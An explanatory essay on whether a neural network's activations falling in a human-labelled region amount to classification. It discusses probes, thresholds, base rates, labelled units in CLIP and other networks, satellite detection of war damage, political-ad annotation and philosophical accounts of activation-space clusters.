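# Has a neural network classified its input when its activations fall in a region labelled with a human category?

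## Activations, regions and labels

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Engineers write the procedure by which the network learns from examples, but not the rules it learns, so anyone who wants to know how a trained network works has to look at the numbers inside it. These numbers often form patterns. Photographs of one actor, pictures of bombed streets or articles about one border dispute may produce numbers that lie close together, and researchers name the region where they lie. People can then easily say that the network has recognised the actor or classified the street as a war zone.

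That step raises two questions that people easily confuse. The first is how far the category belongs to the network and how far it belongs to the person who labelled the region. The second is whether there must be an exact line between inputs the network has classified and inputs it has not, when nothing requires it to pick one answer from a list. Discussing these questions requires some vocabulary.

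### How an input becomes a point

A digital picture reaches a network as a list of numbers for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A unit in the first layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and puts the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. If a unit receives 0.6 and 0.2, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.3, its total is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.7. This total is positive, so the function leaves it unchanged and the unit's activation is 0.7. Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, up to the output. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

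Researchers learn what the layers come to respond to by observing them. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Categorization*, a textbook page about the brain that uses the same arithmetic, describes a typical sequence for faces in which units in successive layers respond to edges, junctions of lines, more complex shapes, individual people, and finally categories that help in choosing an action. Several categorisations can be active at once, so that one face registers as female, old and happy. The page also describes a single unit in two ways. As a detector, the unit fires for one kind of thing and stays quiet for the rest. As a projection, it measures how far an input lies along some dimension, and intermediate values are as valid as the extremes. Both descriptions fit, but only the detector view suggests a cutoff between inputs that belong to a category and inputs that don't.

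Language models work on the same principle with a different layout. Most of them are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of research on the internals of networks. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to that list instead of replacing it:

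new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small ordinary neural network, transforms the result. Models that take both pictures and text cut each picture into patches, which they also treat as tokens.

A layer's activation space contains one point for each possible list of the layer's activations. If the layer has two units, its activations are a pair of numbers, which one can plot as a point on paper. Distance and direction work the same way in the four-thousand-dimensional space of a layer with four thousand units. A transformer produces a separate point for every token at every layer, so anyone describing the activations of a photograph has to specify the layer and the token position.

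### Regions, probes and thresholds

A labelled region is a part of activation space that an observer has named after a human category. Such regions are not hard to find. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports a test on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which makes pictures from written prompts. The test used ten words, including "horse", "pony", "truck" and "castle", in fifty prompts each that differed only in that word. Halfway through making a picture, the activations in one middle layer formed a concentrated cluster for each word, and each cluster was named after the word already in its prompts. The regions often lay next to one another.

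Observers usually find a category's region by training a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts the category from the activations. The probe is not part of the network, so deleting it would not change the network's outputs. A linear probe computes a score by multiplying each activation by a weight, summing the results and adding a constant. The observer then chooses a threshold, and inputs that score at or above it count as belonging to the category. In activation space, this threshold is a flat boundary with the labelled region on one side.

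A region need not have a straight edge. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, gave a more general definition. The user supplies some inputs that show the concept and the same number that do not, and the network turns all of them into points. For any location in activation space one then takes the average closeness to the positive points and subtracts the average closeness to the negative ones. The region is where the result is above zero. (For large sets of examples they use a quicker method, a support vector classifier, to much the same end.)

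Crabbé and van der Schaar support this definition with the example of a network that sorts animals into tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the activations for tigers and zebras lie at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, a straight line can separate any two species, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. A curved region can still contain both striped corners without the other two. They point out that there is no reason to expect the network to make striped and plain animals separable by a straight line, because it was never given "striped" as a label.

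When a probe predicts a category well, the category is decodable from the activations, but the network may not use it. Activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues note, and a probe will detect these as readily as anything else. They reserve the term "feature" for a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and also affects what the model does with it. A good probe score shows only that the first condition is met. Testing the second requires experiments that change the activations and observe the output.

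### From scores to an answer

Many networks end with one score for each possible class, which softmax and argmax turn into an answer. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0.1 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, which add up to one and so can serve as probabilities. Argmax then picks the class with the highest score and drops the rest, so the output no longer shows that the second class was not far behind.

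Argmax is the standard example of a forced discrete output, a step that makes the system give exactly one answer from a fixed list. With only two options, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any score z into a number between 0 and 1 (0.5 when z = 0).

### Three cases

The first running case is a photograph of a known person. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, a reference face and four candidates, and asked which candidate was the same person. Some faces were of celebrities the model could identify, and an image generator had created the others. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B answered correctly for 83.9% of the known faces and 65.7% of the unknown ones, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then ignored the model's answer and chose the candidate whose activations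 were most similar to those of the reference face, using the layer that worked best. This was correct for 92.8% of the known faces and 74.1% of the unknown ones. They call the method representation probing, although it compares activations directly and trains no probe.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) used linear probes to separate things that vision-language models recognised from things they did not. Probes on the activations for the picture itself scored an average of 83 to 85 out of 100 across four models, depending on the layer. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and found a single unit that fires for Donald Trump and, more weakly, for Mike Pence. Units of this sort respond to photographs of their subject, drawings and pictures of the written name.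 The weaker activation for Pence does not by itself settle whether he falls inside the unit's category.

The second case is a picture of a war zone. In *Multimodal Analysis of State-Funded News Coverage of the Israel–Hamas War*, Miehling and Kübler (2026) used a smaller model of the Qwen3-VL family to sort more than 94,000 frames from short news videos into seven types of scene. "Combat or military action" covered weapons, explosions and armed soldiers, while "destruction or humanitarian crisis" covered rubble, collapsed buildings and refugees. The model correctly classified 86.9% of a hand-checked sample of 799 frames. The two categories repeatedly overlapped, since a damaged street may be the site of fighting or of its aftermath. The study did not examine activations. The model wrote down a category for each frame, and its instructions let it abstain or choose "other or unknown" when the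 picture was unclear.

The third case, a text about a political dispute, requires separating the text's topic from the side it takes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked language models which side is justified in disputes such as those over Kashmir and the Kuril islands. An article on Kashmir belongs to the category "about the Kashmir dispute" whatever its author thinks. "Favours India" is a different category, and a text can belong to it to varying degrees.

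Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, measured that second kind. They had eleven models write passages for, against and neutrally about fourteen topics in sixteen languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a probe on ten passages for and ten against, then used it to place the ten neutral ones on a scale from −1 to +1. In 94.9% of the combinations, the passages for a position scored higher on average than those against it. Single passages were harder to tell apart. Among passages held back from training, one written in favour outscored one written against about 79% of the time. The activations came from separate embedding models, which turn a text into one list of numbers, so the probe locates the text in another network's space and doesn't show what happened in the model that wrote it. Finding that out requires examining the activations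 of the writing model itself, as *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) did when it derived directions for political concepts from language models' own activations.

### A network with two hidden units

Real activation spaces are too large for working by hand, so it helps to have a made-up one. Suppose a news agency runs a small scene network. Its last layer before the output has two units, and their activations are h = (h1, h2). The network's only output is the probability of sending the picture to a human reviewer:

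p = σ(6h1 − 3)

Two observers study it. One trains a "war zone" probe and labels the region where s ≥ 0:

s = 4h1 + 2h2 − 3

The other is interested in collapsed buildings, trains a "rubble" probe on the same two units and labels the region where r ≥ 0:

r = 5h1 − h2 − 1.5

The network now receives three pictures. Picture A shows soldiers in a shelled street. Picture B shows a collapsed block of flats, but not whether a shell or an earthquake destroyed it. Picture C shows a beach. The war-zone score for A is 4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.8 − 3 = 1.4, and the other values are calculated the same way.

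| Picture | Activations (h1, h2) | War-zone score s | Rubble score r | Probability of review p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | (0.2, 0.1) | −2.0 | −0.6 | 0.14 |

A lies in both regions and C in neither. B is well inside the rubble region but exactly on the edge of the war-zone region. It counts as a member of the war-zone region only because the observer chose "≥" when they could equally well have chosen ">".

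The edges of the regions are two straight lines that cross near (0.43, 0.64) and divide the plane into four parts. A picture at (0.4, 0.2) would fall under "rubble" but not "war zone", with scores of 0.3 and −1. A picture at (0.4, 0.9) would fall under "war zone" but not "rubble", as one might want for a checkpoint on an undamaged road.

The war-zone observer can also apply the sigmoid to the score and read the result as a probability, which gives 0.80 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.12 for C. The threshold s ≥ 0 then corresponds to a probability of at least 0.5. An observer who wants fewer false alarms might require at least 0.9, which would exclude A from the region without any change to the network.

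### Four things "classified" may mean

Did the network classify picture A as a war zone? People who disagree about this may simply have different things in mind.

They may mean that the network gave a class as its output. In this sense the answer is no, because the scene network has no output called "war zone". It gives a probability of review, 0.77, which is not a class. If the agency adds a rule that sends pictures with a probability of at least one half to a reviewer, the system does classify A by output, but as "send to reviewer". Miehling and Kübler's model did classify its frames in this sense, because its output was a scene type.

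If they mean that the activations fall in a labelled region, the answer is yes, because the score of 1.4 is above the threshold of zero. Classification by region and classification by output can differ in practice. In the face experiment, Qwen3-VL 8B's activations matched known faces correctly more often than its answers did. *What do your logits know?* (2026), a study of how much internal information remains in a model's final scores, cites a range of earlier work in which probes recovered information from the inner layers that the model's next-word predictions did not contain.

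In a more demanding sense, the network has classified its input if the parts after the hidden units treat the resulting state as a category. They would respond in much the same way to everything in the war-zone region, and differently to things outside it. The probe score alone cannot establish this. In the scene network the later part is one short formula, so one can read off what it responds to, but in a large model finding this out takes experiments.

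Finally, "classified" may mean judged: the network judges that the picture shows a war zone, and is right or wrong about that. This is what the word ordinarily means when applied to people, and it requires more than sorting. A sieve sorts gravel by size without judging any stone to be large. Writers on language models sometimes adopt this sense without saying so. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted whether statements were true from the activations in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and was right 94% of the time on a test set of unambiguous truths and lies. From such results the paper concludes that "the model is determining the truth of a statement" by its early to middle layers. The 94% accuracy is evidence that the truth of clear-cut statements can be decoded from layer 12. "Determining" implies that the model judges whether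 the statement is true, or at least uses that information, and either claim needs further evidence.

### The two claims

If "the network classified this picture as a war zone" means only that the picture's activations fall in a region labelled with that category, then classification is observer-dependent, meaning that it holds only relative to someone's choice of categories, data, reading method or purpose. Picture B has the same activations, (0.5, 0.5), for both observers, but it is on the edge of the region for one and well inside it for the other.

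Once the probe and threshold are chosen, whether s reaches zero is a matter of arithmetic that an observer can get wrong, so the answer is not arbitrary. The claim applies only to this sense of "classified", not to the other three. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering defends a much stronger view, that what a physical system computes is itself relative to an interpretation. Anyone who rejects the weaker claim has to find something in the network that determines one region, and one name for it, independently of an observer.

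The second claim is that where there is no forced discrete output, there need not be a sharp line between classifying and not classifying. As h1 rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the scene network's probability of review rises continuously from 0.14 to 0.77, and no step in the formula marks a point where "not classified" becomes "classified". The agency's rule about one half would supply such a point. The claim is compatible with some networks having an abrupt internal change without such a rule. To reject it, someone would have to show that every network must have such a change, or that the word "classify" itself fixes an exact point.

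Neither claim follows from the other. The war-zone region has a sharp edge even though an observer drew it. A category could also belong to the network, in the sense that the network's later layers respond to it whatever people call it, and still have a gradual boundary.

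## Where the human categories come from

The two observers of the scene network got different results for picture B because one was interested in war zones and the other in rubble. Researchers who study real networks also have to choose a list of categories, examples of each, people to label the examples, other inputs to compare them with, and a threshold. Changing any of these choices can change which inputs count as recognised, often without any change to the network.

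### The list of categories

Mueller, Groeger and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring war destruction from space using machine learning*, looked for destroyed buildings in satellite pictures of six Syrian cities from 2011 to 2017. They cut the pictures into patches of about 32 by 32 metres and trained a network to compare each patch with an early picture of the same place. The categories came from UNOSAT, the United Nations' satellite analysis programme, whose staff had inspected pictures by eye and marked buildings as moderately damaged, severely damaged or completely destroyed.

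Mueller and colleagues used only the last category, because the other kinds of damage were not always clearly visible from above. They counted a patch as destroyed if it contained at least one "destroyed" mark. A street of severely damaged houses could therefore be labelled "not destroyed", and including severe damage would have reversed that label.

The network's input also did not include the cause of the damage. The researchers knew that heavy weapons caused the rubble because they knew the place and the dates. They suggest that future versions could first train on 98,000 buildings from natural disasters, which would help only if the two kinds of destruction look somewhat alike. The category includes "war" partly because of what people knew about Syria.

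Political themes are harder to turn into a list. Magnani and Segerberg (2021), in *On the conditions for integrating deep learning*, discuss how one might find pictures that present climate change as a matter for elites, such as politicians at summits. No ready-made network has an output called "eliteness", so a researcher has to assemble it from existing labels, such as "suit", "tie" and "microphone". Using "microphone" helps to find speeches but could also include pictures of singers. The researcher must also decide whether being about elites is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. Magnani and Segerberg point out that researchers often refine such themes during the analysis, so there may be no fixed list at the start.

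Some categories are easier than others to learn from appearance alone. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) reports that monkeys can extend many sorting rules, such as animate versus inanimate, to new pictures, but fail on culturally defined ones. They behave more like networks trained only on images than like humans. "War zone" and "political dispute" depend heavily on culture, so a network would probably need captions, labels or other text from people to learn them.

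### The examples

Even a simple category such as "polar bear" depends on the examples. Magnani and Segerberg wanted to find polar bears in about half a million frames from YouTube videos, to study how people present climate change. They tested a ready-made network with an output called "ice_bear" on 97 pictures from a Google image search and 107 from Wikimedia Commons. It labelled most of these correctly and almost never gave the label to 178 control frames without bears.

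The Google pictures, however, mostly showed bears in the wild. In climate politics the polar bear is also an emblem, and campaigners sometimes dress up as one. Someone studying the emblem, unlike someone studying the animal, may want to count a person in a bear suit as a polar bear. A high score on wildlife photographs supports use only for studying the animal.

Researchers may also have to infer some of their labels. UNOSAT had assessed Aleppo on only four dates, but Mueller and colleagues had 22 later pictures of the city to compare with the early one. They assumed that a destroyed building stayed destroyed and that a building still standing at one assessment had been standing before it. If neither assumption settled a patch's status, they left it out. This gave them nearly 2.3 million labelled examples across the six cities, of which about 51,000 showed destruction. The first assumption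 was reasonable because there was little reconstruction in those years, but a repaired building would still be labelled as destroyed.

The choice of examples affects the name given to a unit inside a network, as well as the score. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite earlier work which found that explanations of units change with the dataset. They also describe a unit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this unit does not mention "John". Observers may therefore name the same unit differently depending on whether they collect the inputs that activate it or its effects on the output.

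### The annotators

People disagree about what is political. *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads* (2021) used data from the news organisation ProPublica to compare volunteers' judgments of advertisements with those of the advertisers. Of the advertisements that advertisers had declared political, 83% were also called political by most volunteers, 15% by only a minority, and 2% by none.

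Out of 100 advertisements that advertisers declared political, all 100 count as political if the advertiser decides, 98 if one volunteer is enough, and 83 if it takes a majority of volunteers. Probes trained on the advertisers' answers and on the majority's would get conflicting labels for 17 of them. Conversely, advertisers had not declared 4% of the advertisements that the study classes as "strong political". The study concludes that restrictions on political advertising are problematic if the answer depends on who does the labelling.

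Annotators also disagree about what an advertisement is about. *On Detecting Policy-Related Political Ads* (2023) examined advertisements from the 2022 French election. Annotators assigned policy categories to each advertisement and could choose more than one. For 16% of the advertisements, they did not agree on any category. The study also measured agreement with a coefficient, where 1 usually means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was above 0.3, which the study calls fair, for every category, but above 0.6 for only five. Annotators agreed much more on advertisements with one or two categories than on those with three or more.

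Two expert annotators also disagreed at first. After discussing the disputed advertisements and rereading the instructions several times, they settled on at least one shared category for each. The final test set kept only the categories on which both experts agreed. This is sensible for getting reliable answers, but it removes many of the disputed labels, so a high score on the test set is weak evidence about the cases where people disagree.

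Annotators are also limited by what they know. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues found three units in one version of CLIP that responded to different parts of Africa. They suspected the units differed in more than flags and country names, but wrote that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate how. An artificial image made to activate the South African unit contained the word "Imbewu", which they learned was the name of a South African television drama. People from those regions might have labelled the units more precisely.

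### The contrast class

A category has to be told apart from a set of other inputs, called the contrast class. A description such as "text about rivers" easily separates passages about rivers from random text, but a description has to be much more exact to separate them from passages about lakes and canals.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of units in a language model. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages in which the unit fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of that paper, had earlier run a harder test, reported in DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026). For each of 200 randomly chosen units, AI agents wrote new texts that should activate the unit according to its description, and others that were close in meaning but should not. Where the descriptions could be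 tested, 76% of the first group produced strong activations, as did 11% of the second. Only this test measures how well a description distinguishes texts that activate a unit from similar texts that do not.

The share of a classifier's alarms that are correct also depends on how common the category is. Mueller and colleagues give the example of 100,000 satellite images, of which 1,000 show destruction. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the images that show destruction and raises a false alarm for 15% of the rest. It then raises 900 correct alarms and 0.15 × 99,000 = 14,850 false ones, so fewer than 6% of its alarms are correct. With 1,000 images of each kind, the same classifier would raise 900 correct alarms and 150 false ones, so 86% would be correct.

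In general, let b be the share of places that are destroyed, t the share of destroyed places that set off an alarm and f the share of intact places that do so. Then

share of alarms that are correct = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

False alarms outnumber correct ones when (1 − b)f is larger than bt. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.15, this happens when fewer than one place in seven is destroyed, because 15% of the intact places then outnumber 90% of the destroyed ones. Even in Aleppo in September 2016, only 2.8% of the images of populated areas contained a destroyed building.

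This lowered the network's average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds. It was 0.86 on a sample with equal numbers of destroyed and intact patches, but 0.24 on the actual proportions. A second program that took account of neighbouring patches and of earlier and later pictures raised it to 0.43.

### The threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases. At one setting, the Syrian system found 80% of destroyed patches and raised false alarms for 17% of the others. At a higher threshold, it found 50% and raised false alarms for 2.5%. The table applies the formula above to these rates and to the share of labelled patches that were destroyed in each place, on the simplifying assumption that the error rates are the same everywhere.

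| Threshold | Daraa (1.00% destroyed) | All six cities (2.26%) | Homs (8.26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4.5% of alarms correct | 9.8% | 29.8% |
| Higher | 16.8% | 31.6% | 64.3% |

The system produces a continuous score. To draw a map with two colours, Mueller and colleagues chose the cutoff at which the system found half of the destroyed patches in the test data. An aid agency that wanted to miss as few places as possible could reasonably choose a lower cutoff. Mueller and colleagues recommend that people check the results where precision matters.

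The CLIP unit for Donald Trump shows how a threshold can also affect what a region seems to be about. Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images that activated the unit by different amounts, and labelled them by hand without seeing the activations. Above 30 standard deviations from zero, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The unit also responded to his political symbols, such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Images of Mike Pence and of Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with Trump, activated it more weakly.

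At the other end, activations were negative for rainbow flags, Martin Luther King Jr., the rapper Eminem and the video game Fortnite. The researchers had not expected the result for images about black and gay rights and had only four such images, so they tested the top ten image-search results for each of "black rights" and "gay rights". Most of these images had activations about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero.

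"Donald Trump" is a good name for what the unit responds to if the threshold is 30, but "Trump and things associated with him" would be better if the threshold is just above zero. Goh and colleagues compare such units to a "landscape of person-associations" in which the person is the highest peak. They warn that their method measures how many strongly activating images fit the label, not how many images of Trump activate the unit weakly. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises through combinations of units, so it can recognise a person who has no such unit.

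Another CLIP unit, which responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", changes more abruptly. Its strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium ones seem to be mostly about ethnicity. The researchers suggest this is because flags are rare and are strong evidence of a region, while people appear in many pictures and are weak evidence. If an observer chose the label "African country" from the strongest examples alone and then applied it at a medium threshold, many pictures would get the label because of how the people in them look.

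These results date from 2021. Cammarata's more recent *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* takes up the same issue in language models. It estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a unit's activation. Cammarata adds that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as one thing. The essay mentions a Trump unit that also activates weakly for hats with his slogan and people related to him, much as in CLIP.

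Tigges and colleagues found that the strongest activations have most of the influence on later parts of the model and are also the easiest to describe precisely. Observers therefore have a reason, not based only on their own purposes, to prefer a high threshold, although the finding doesn't determine its exact value.

### How often labelled units respond to something else

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often a unit fires for images that do not fit its label. They labelled the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a network that classifies pictures of scenes, choosing from about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The unit labelled "buffet" fired for 84% of pictures of buffets and 33% of pictures without one. When they counted only activations above 20% of the unit's maximum, the second figure fell to 12%,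 and above 60% it fell to 0.8%. The unit labelled "building" fired for 72% of pictures without that label, but for only 2.3% above 60% of its maximum.

Those figures come from images found through Google. When Dalal and colleagues used another collection, ADE20K, the "buffet" unit passed the 20% threshold for 26% of pictures without a buffet, about twice the rate for the Google images. For many other labels, the error rate was lower on ADE20K. The unit and the threshold were the same in both tests, so a label's error rate depends on the images used to measure it.

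They also tried requiring several units to fire together. One of the units labelled "skyscraper" fired for 55% of pictures without a skyscraper. Requiring it and three other units to fire reduced this to 13%, but the share of skyscraper pictures that passed also fell, from 99% to 81%.

The 12% is the share of pictures without a buffet that push the "buffet" unit past the 20% threshold. Dalal and colleagues interpret it as meaning that at most about 12% of the unit's detections are wrong, which does not follow, for the same reason that most alarms in the Syrian example are false. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 pictures show a buffet. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 would pass the threshold, so even if all 100 buffets passed, more than 90% of the detections would be wrong. Someone who wants to know whether a particular picture shows a buffet also has to know how common buffets are.

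### The unit for cats and cars

Some errors can also mean that the label is wrong. InceptionV1, an early image network, has a unit, 4e:55, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Goh and colleagues considered whether the two might share some feature, such as a resemblance between cat eyes and headlights. They rejected this because feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until it activates a unit strongly, had produced both a complete cat's head with whiskers and the metal and corners of a car. They concluded that the unit stood for "cat or car". Other researchers often cited 4e:55 as evidence that networks put unrelated concepts into one unit.

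In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2021 study, said the best-known examples of this kind in vision models were errors. According to DeepTech深科技's report, Cammarata now says 4e:55 responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and some flames and jets of water also activate it, and round shapes tend to suppress it.

The older pictures seem to have misled researchers partly because of the network's training data. 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that cats and dogs were very common in that data, and that a program searching for the strongest possible activation can add whiskers and fur along the way. Cammarata's team kept the search closer to the activations that real images produce and looked at what suppressed the unit most.

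Changing the unit's label from "cat or car" to "V shape" changes which responses count as errors, even though the unit itself stays the same. A fox that activates the unit goes from a false positive to a correct detection, and a cat's round face that fails to activate it is no longer a miss.

Labels are not entirely arbitrary, since the new description accounts for the foxes, the flames and the effect of round shapes, while "cat or car" does not. People can be wrong about what a unit responds to, and better experiments can correct them. But people still supply the concept, and a list of only kinds of object would not have included "V shape". Tigges and colleagues make the related point that whether a unit has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept.

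### Output units need names too

These problems also apply to a network's outputs. An output unit called "polar bear" is only a position in a list of numbers, and its name is in a separate table that people wrote. If someone swapped "polar bear" and "pizza" in that table, every activation would stay the same, but the system would report different classes. Forcing the network to give a single answer therefore identifies the unit with the highest score without establishing what that unit stands for.

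Many image networks take their category names from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which borrowed its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. With CLIP, users can write their own list of descriptions, and the system selects the one that best matches the picture, so adding or removing a description can change the answer. The rule that only the highest-scoring label counts is also a choice. Magnani and Segerberg also tried counting a picture as a polar bear if that label was among the five highest-scoring ones.

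The winning unit may also respond to something other than what its name suggests. Goh and colleagues tested a classifier built on CLIP with a picture of a chihuahua. "Chihuahua" won with 17.5%, but when they wrote the word "pizza" across the picture eight times, "pizza" won with 83.7%. In another test, adding dollar signs to 1,000 photographs changed the answer to "piggy bank" for 36% of them. It is clear which class won, but "piggy bank" only partly describes what makes that class win.

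A good reply to this argument is that when a network learns from labelled examples, the labels help to determine its weights. Each time a training picture has the label "polar bear", the training program adjusts the network so that one particular output scores higher. If the annotators had given that label to other pictures, the network would have turned out differently. A label that an observer adds to a finished network has no such effect. A probe also learns from labelled examples, and can sometimes learn even arbitrary labels, but those examples change only the probe, not the network. Swapping the names of two trained outputs would therefore be a mistake, because the names would no longer match the pictures that had shaped those outputs.

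This ties an output unit more firmly to a human category, but only as the annotators applied it. In the Syrian study, "destroyed" means roughly what UNOSAT's staff marked as completely destroyed, combined with the researchers' rule about patches. It doesn't cover everything an aid worker might call destroyed.

CLIP's Trump unit is an intermediate case. The training program never assigned that unit to Trump, and researchers named it afterwards. But CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions that people had written, so human descriptions of who was in a picture had already influenced its weights. Goh and colleagues think CLIP would probably also have developed a unit for Hillary Clinton if its training data had come from 2016 instead of 2019.

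## Whether clusters in the network's activations mark its own categories

If a network's activations for thousands of photographs fall into tight groups with empty space between them, those groups existed before anyone labelled them. An observer who draws a boundary through the empty space therefore seems to follow a division that training produced, even though people chose the labels.

### Shea's account of clusters

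Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, argued that clusters in activation space carry a network's content, which is what its internal states are about. Researchers had often looked for content in single units. Shea objected that this gives long "this or that" descriptions, which change whenever someone adds a unit and rarely match between two networks trained on the same task. He set four requirements for whatever carries the content:

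- It leaves aside the exact activations and weights of one network.
- It still captures something about how the network does its task.
- Other networks trained on the same task can share it.
- It helps to explain how the network can be right about inputs that were not in its training data.

To find clusters, one runs the training examples through the trained network, keeps those it classifies correctly, and plots their activations in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output). A cluster is a group of points that are close to each other and far from the rest.

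Closeness matters because of the next layer's arithmetic. Suppose two inputs differ by d1 and d2 in the activations of two units. For a unit in the next layer with weights w1 and w2, the totals differ by

w1 × d1 + w2 × d2

With weights 2 and −1, the points (0.50, 0.50) and (0.52, 0.49) give totals that differ by only 0.05. Nearby points lead to similar results unless the weights are very large. Distant points can also lead to similar results with some weights. With the weights above, for example, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 1.3) both give 0.5. Shea claims that only closeness ensures similar treatment whatever the weights are.

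Shea's main argument concerns new inputs. When a network processes a photograph it was not trained on, its activations often fall into an existing cluster, and the later layers then process the photograph much like the training examples there. If the answers are also usually right, this is unlikely to be luck. Shea concludes that a cluster has content if the network classifies new inputs correctly, these inputs fall into the same clusters as training examples, they do so because they share some property with those examples, and that property is relevant to the task. The cluster's content is then the relevant property that its members share and that distinguishes them from members of other clusters.

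Some networks' activations cluster by categories the networks were not trained to output. NETtalk, a 1987 network that converted spelling into speech sounds, had outputs for individual sounds, but its hidden layer separated vowels from consonants. Jeffrey Elman trained another network to predict the next word in a text, and its activations separated nouns from verbs, and nouns for living things from other nouns.

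Shea also retells an unpublished story about a network trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It failed on a new batch because the photographers had taken the tank pictures in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network was responding to the light. Anyone who had looked for clusters in the network's activations on the first batch could have found two neat groups and labelled one "tank".

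Shea concedes that clusters may have vague boundaries, so even a category that belongs to the network need not have an exact boundary. He also concedes that the content of hidden clusters is derivative. The outputs mean what the network's builder takes them to mean, and the clusters get their content from their relevance to those outputs. (He suggests that in animals natural selection could take the builder's place.) On this account, where a cluster lies is a fact about the network, but its content depends partly on people.

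### Can positions in activation space fix meaning?

Shea was responding to a long dispute among philosophers. Paul Churchland had proposed that a state's position in activation space determines its meaning. In his early version, each unit stood for a small feature, and a point's coordinates represented a combination of features. By 1998 he held instead that a point gets its content from both its position relative to other points that have content and its causal links to things in the world.

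Shea reports two objections from Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. The first is that states can have similar contents only if they could also have identical ones, and Churchland had explained only similarity. The second is that if each dimension adds something to the meaning, states of a network with three hidden units could never mean the same as states of a network with ten. Each extra unit would change the meaning of every state, just as adding "and H2O" changes the meaning of "wet and potable".

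Churchland had drawn on an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, published in 2000. They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples from the *Munsell Book of Color* into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, using 96, 12, 5 or 1 input units, and varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. After training, they measured the distance in the hidden layer between the samples in each of the 196,251 possible pairs, and ranked the pairs from closest to furthest apart.

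Ranking the distances made it possible to compare networks of different sizes. Suppose the distances for crimson–scarlet, scarlet–navy and crimson–navy are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1 in one network and 1.5, 4.0 and 4.3 in another. The distances differ, but their order is the same. Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives +1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Trained networks scored high when compared with each other, except those with fewer than three hidden units. The input encodings did not score high, so the resemblance must have arisen in training.

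Shea uses this result to answer the objection about size. If networks with three and ten hidden units can sort the samples into the same clusters, an extra unit need not add anything to the meaning. He accepts that two networks must be able to have identical content, and his own account allows this because their clusters can track the same property. But he points out that Laakso and Cottrell's test does not measure clustering, so two networks could score high with points spread evenly through the space. The test is also informative about content only when both networks learned to give the same answers to the same samples. Otherwise, five shades of grey could have the same pattern of distances as five musical notes.

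Neuroscientists and AI researchers now often compare brains and networks by the distances between pairs of activations, a method called representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that the method can lead to wrong conclusions about how the systems work, and think that much of Fodor and Lepore's criticism applies to it too.

Networks trained on the same task can arrange the same inputs differently. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* reports an experiment with copies of an image network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies performed almost equally well, with accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9% for one design. But the distances between the activations for 1,000 test images differed from copy to copy, especially in the deeper layers.

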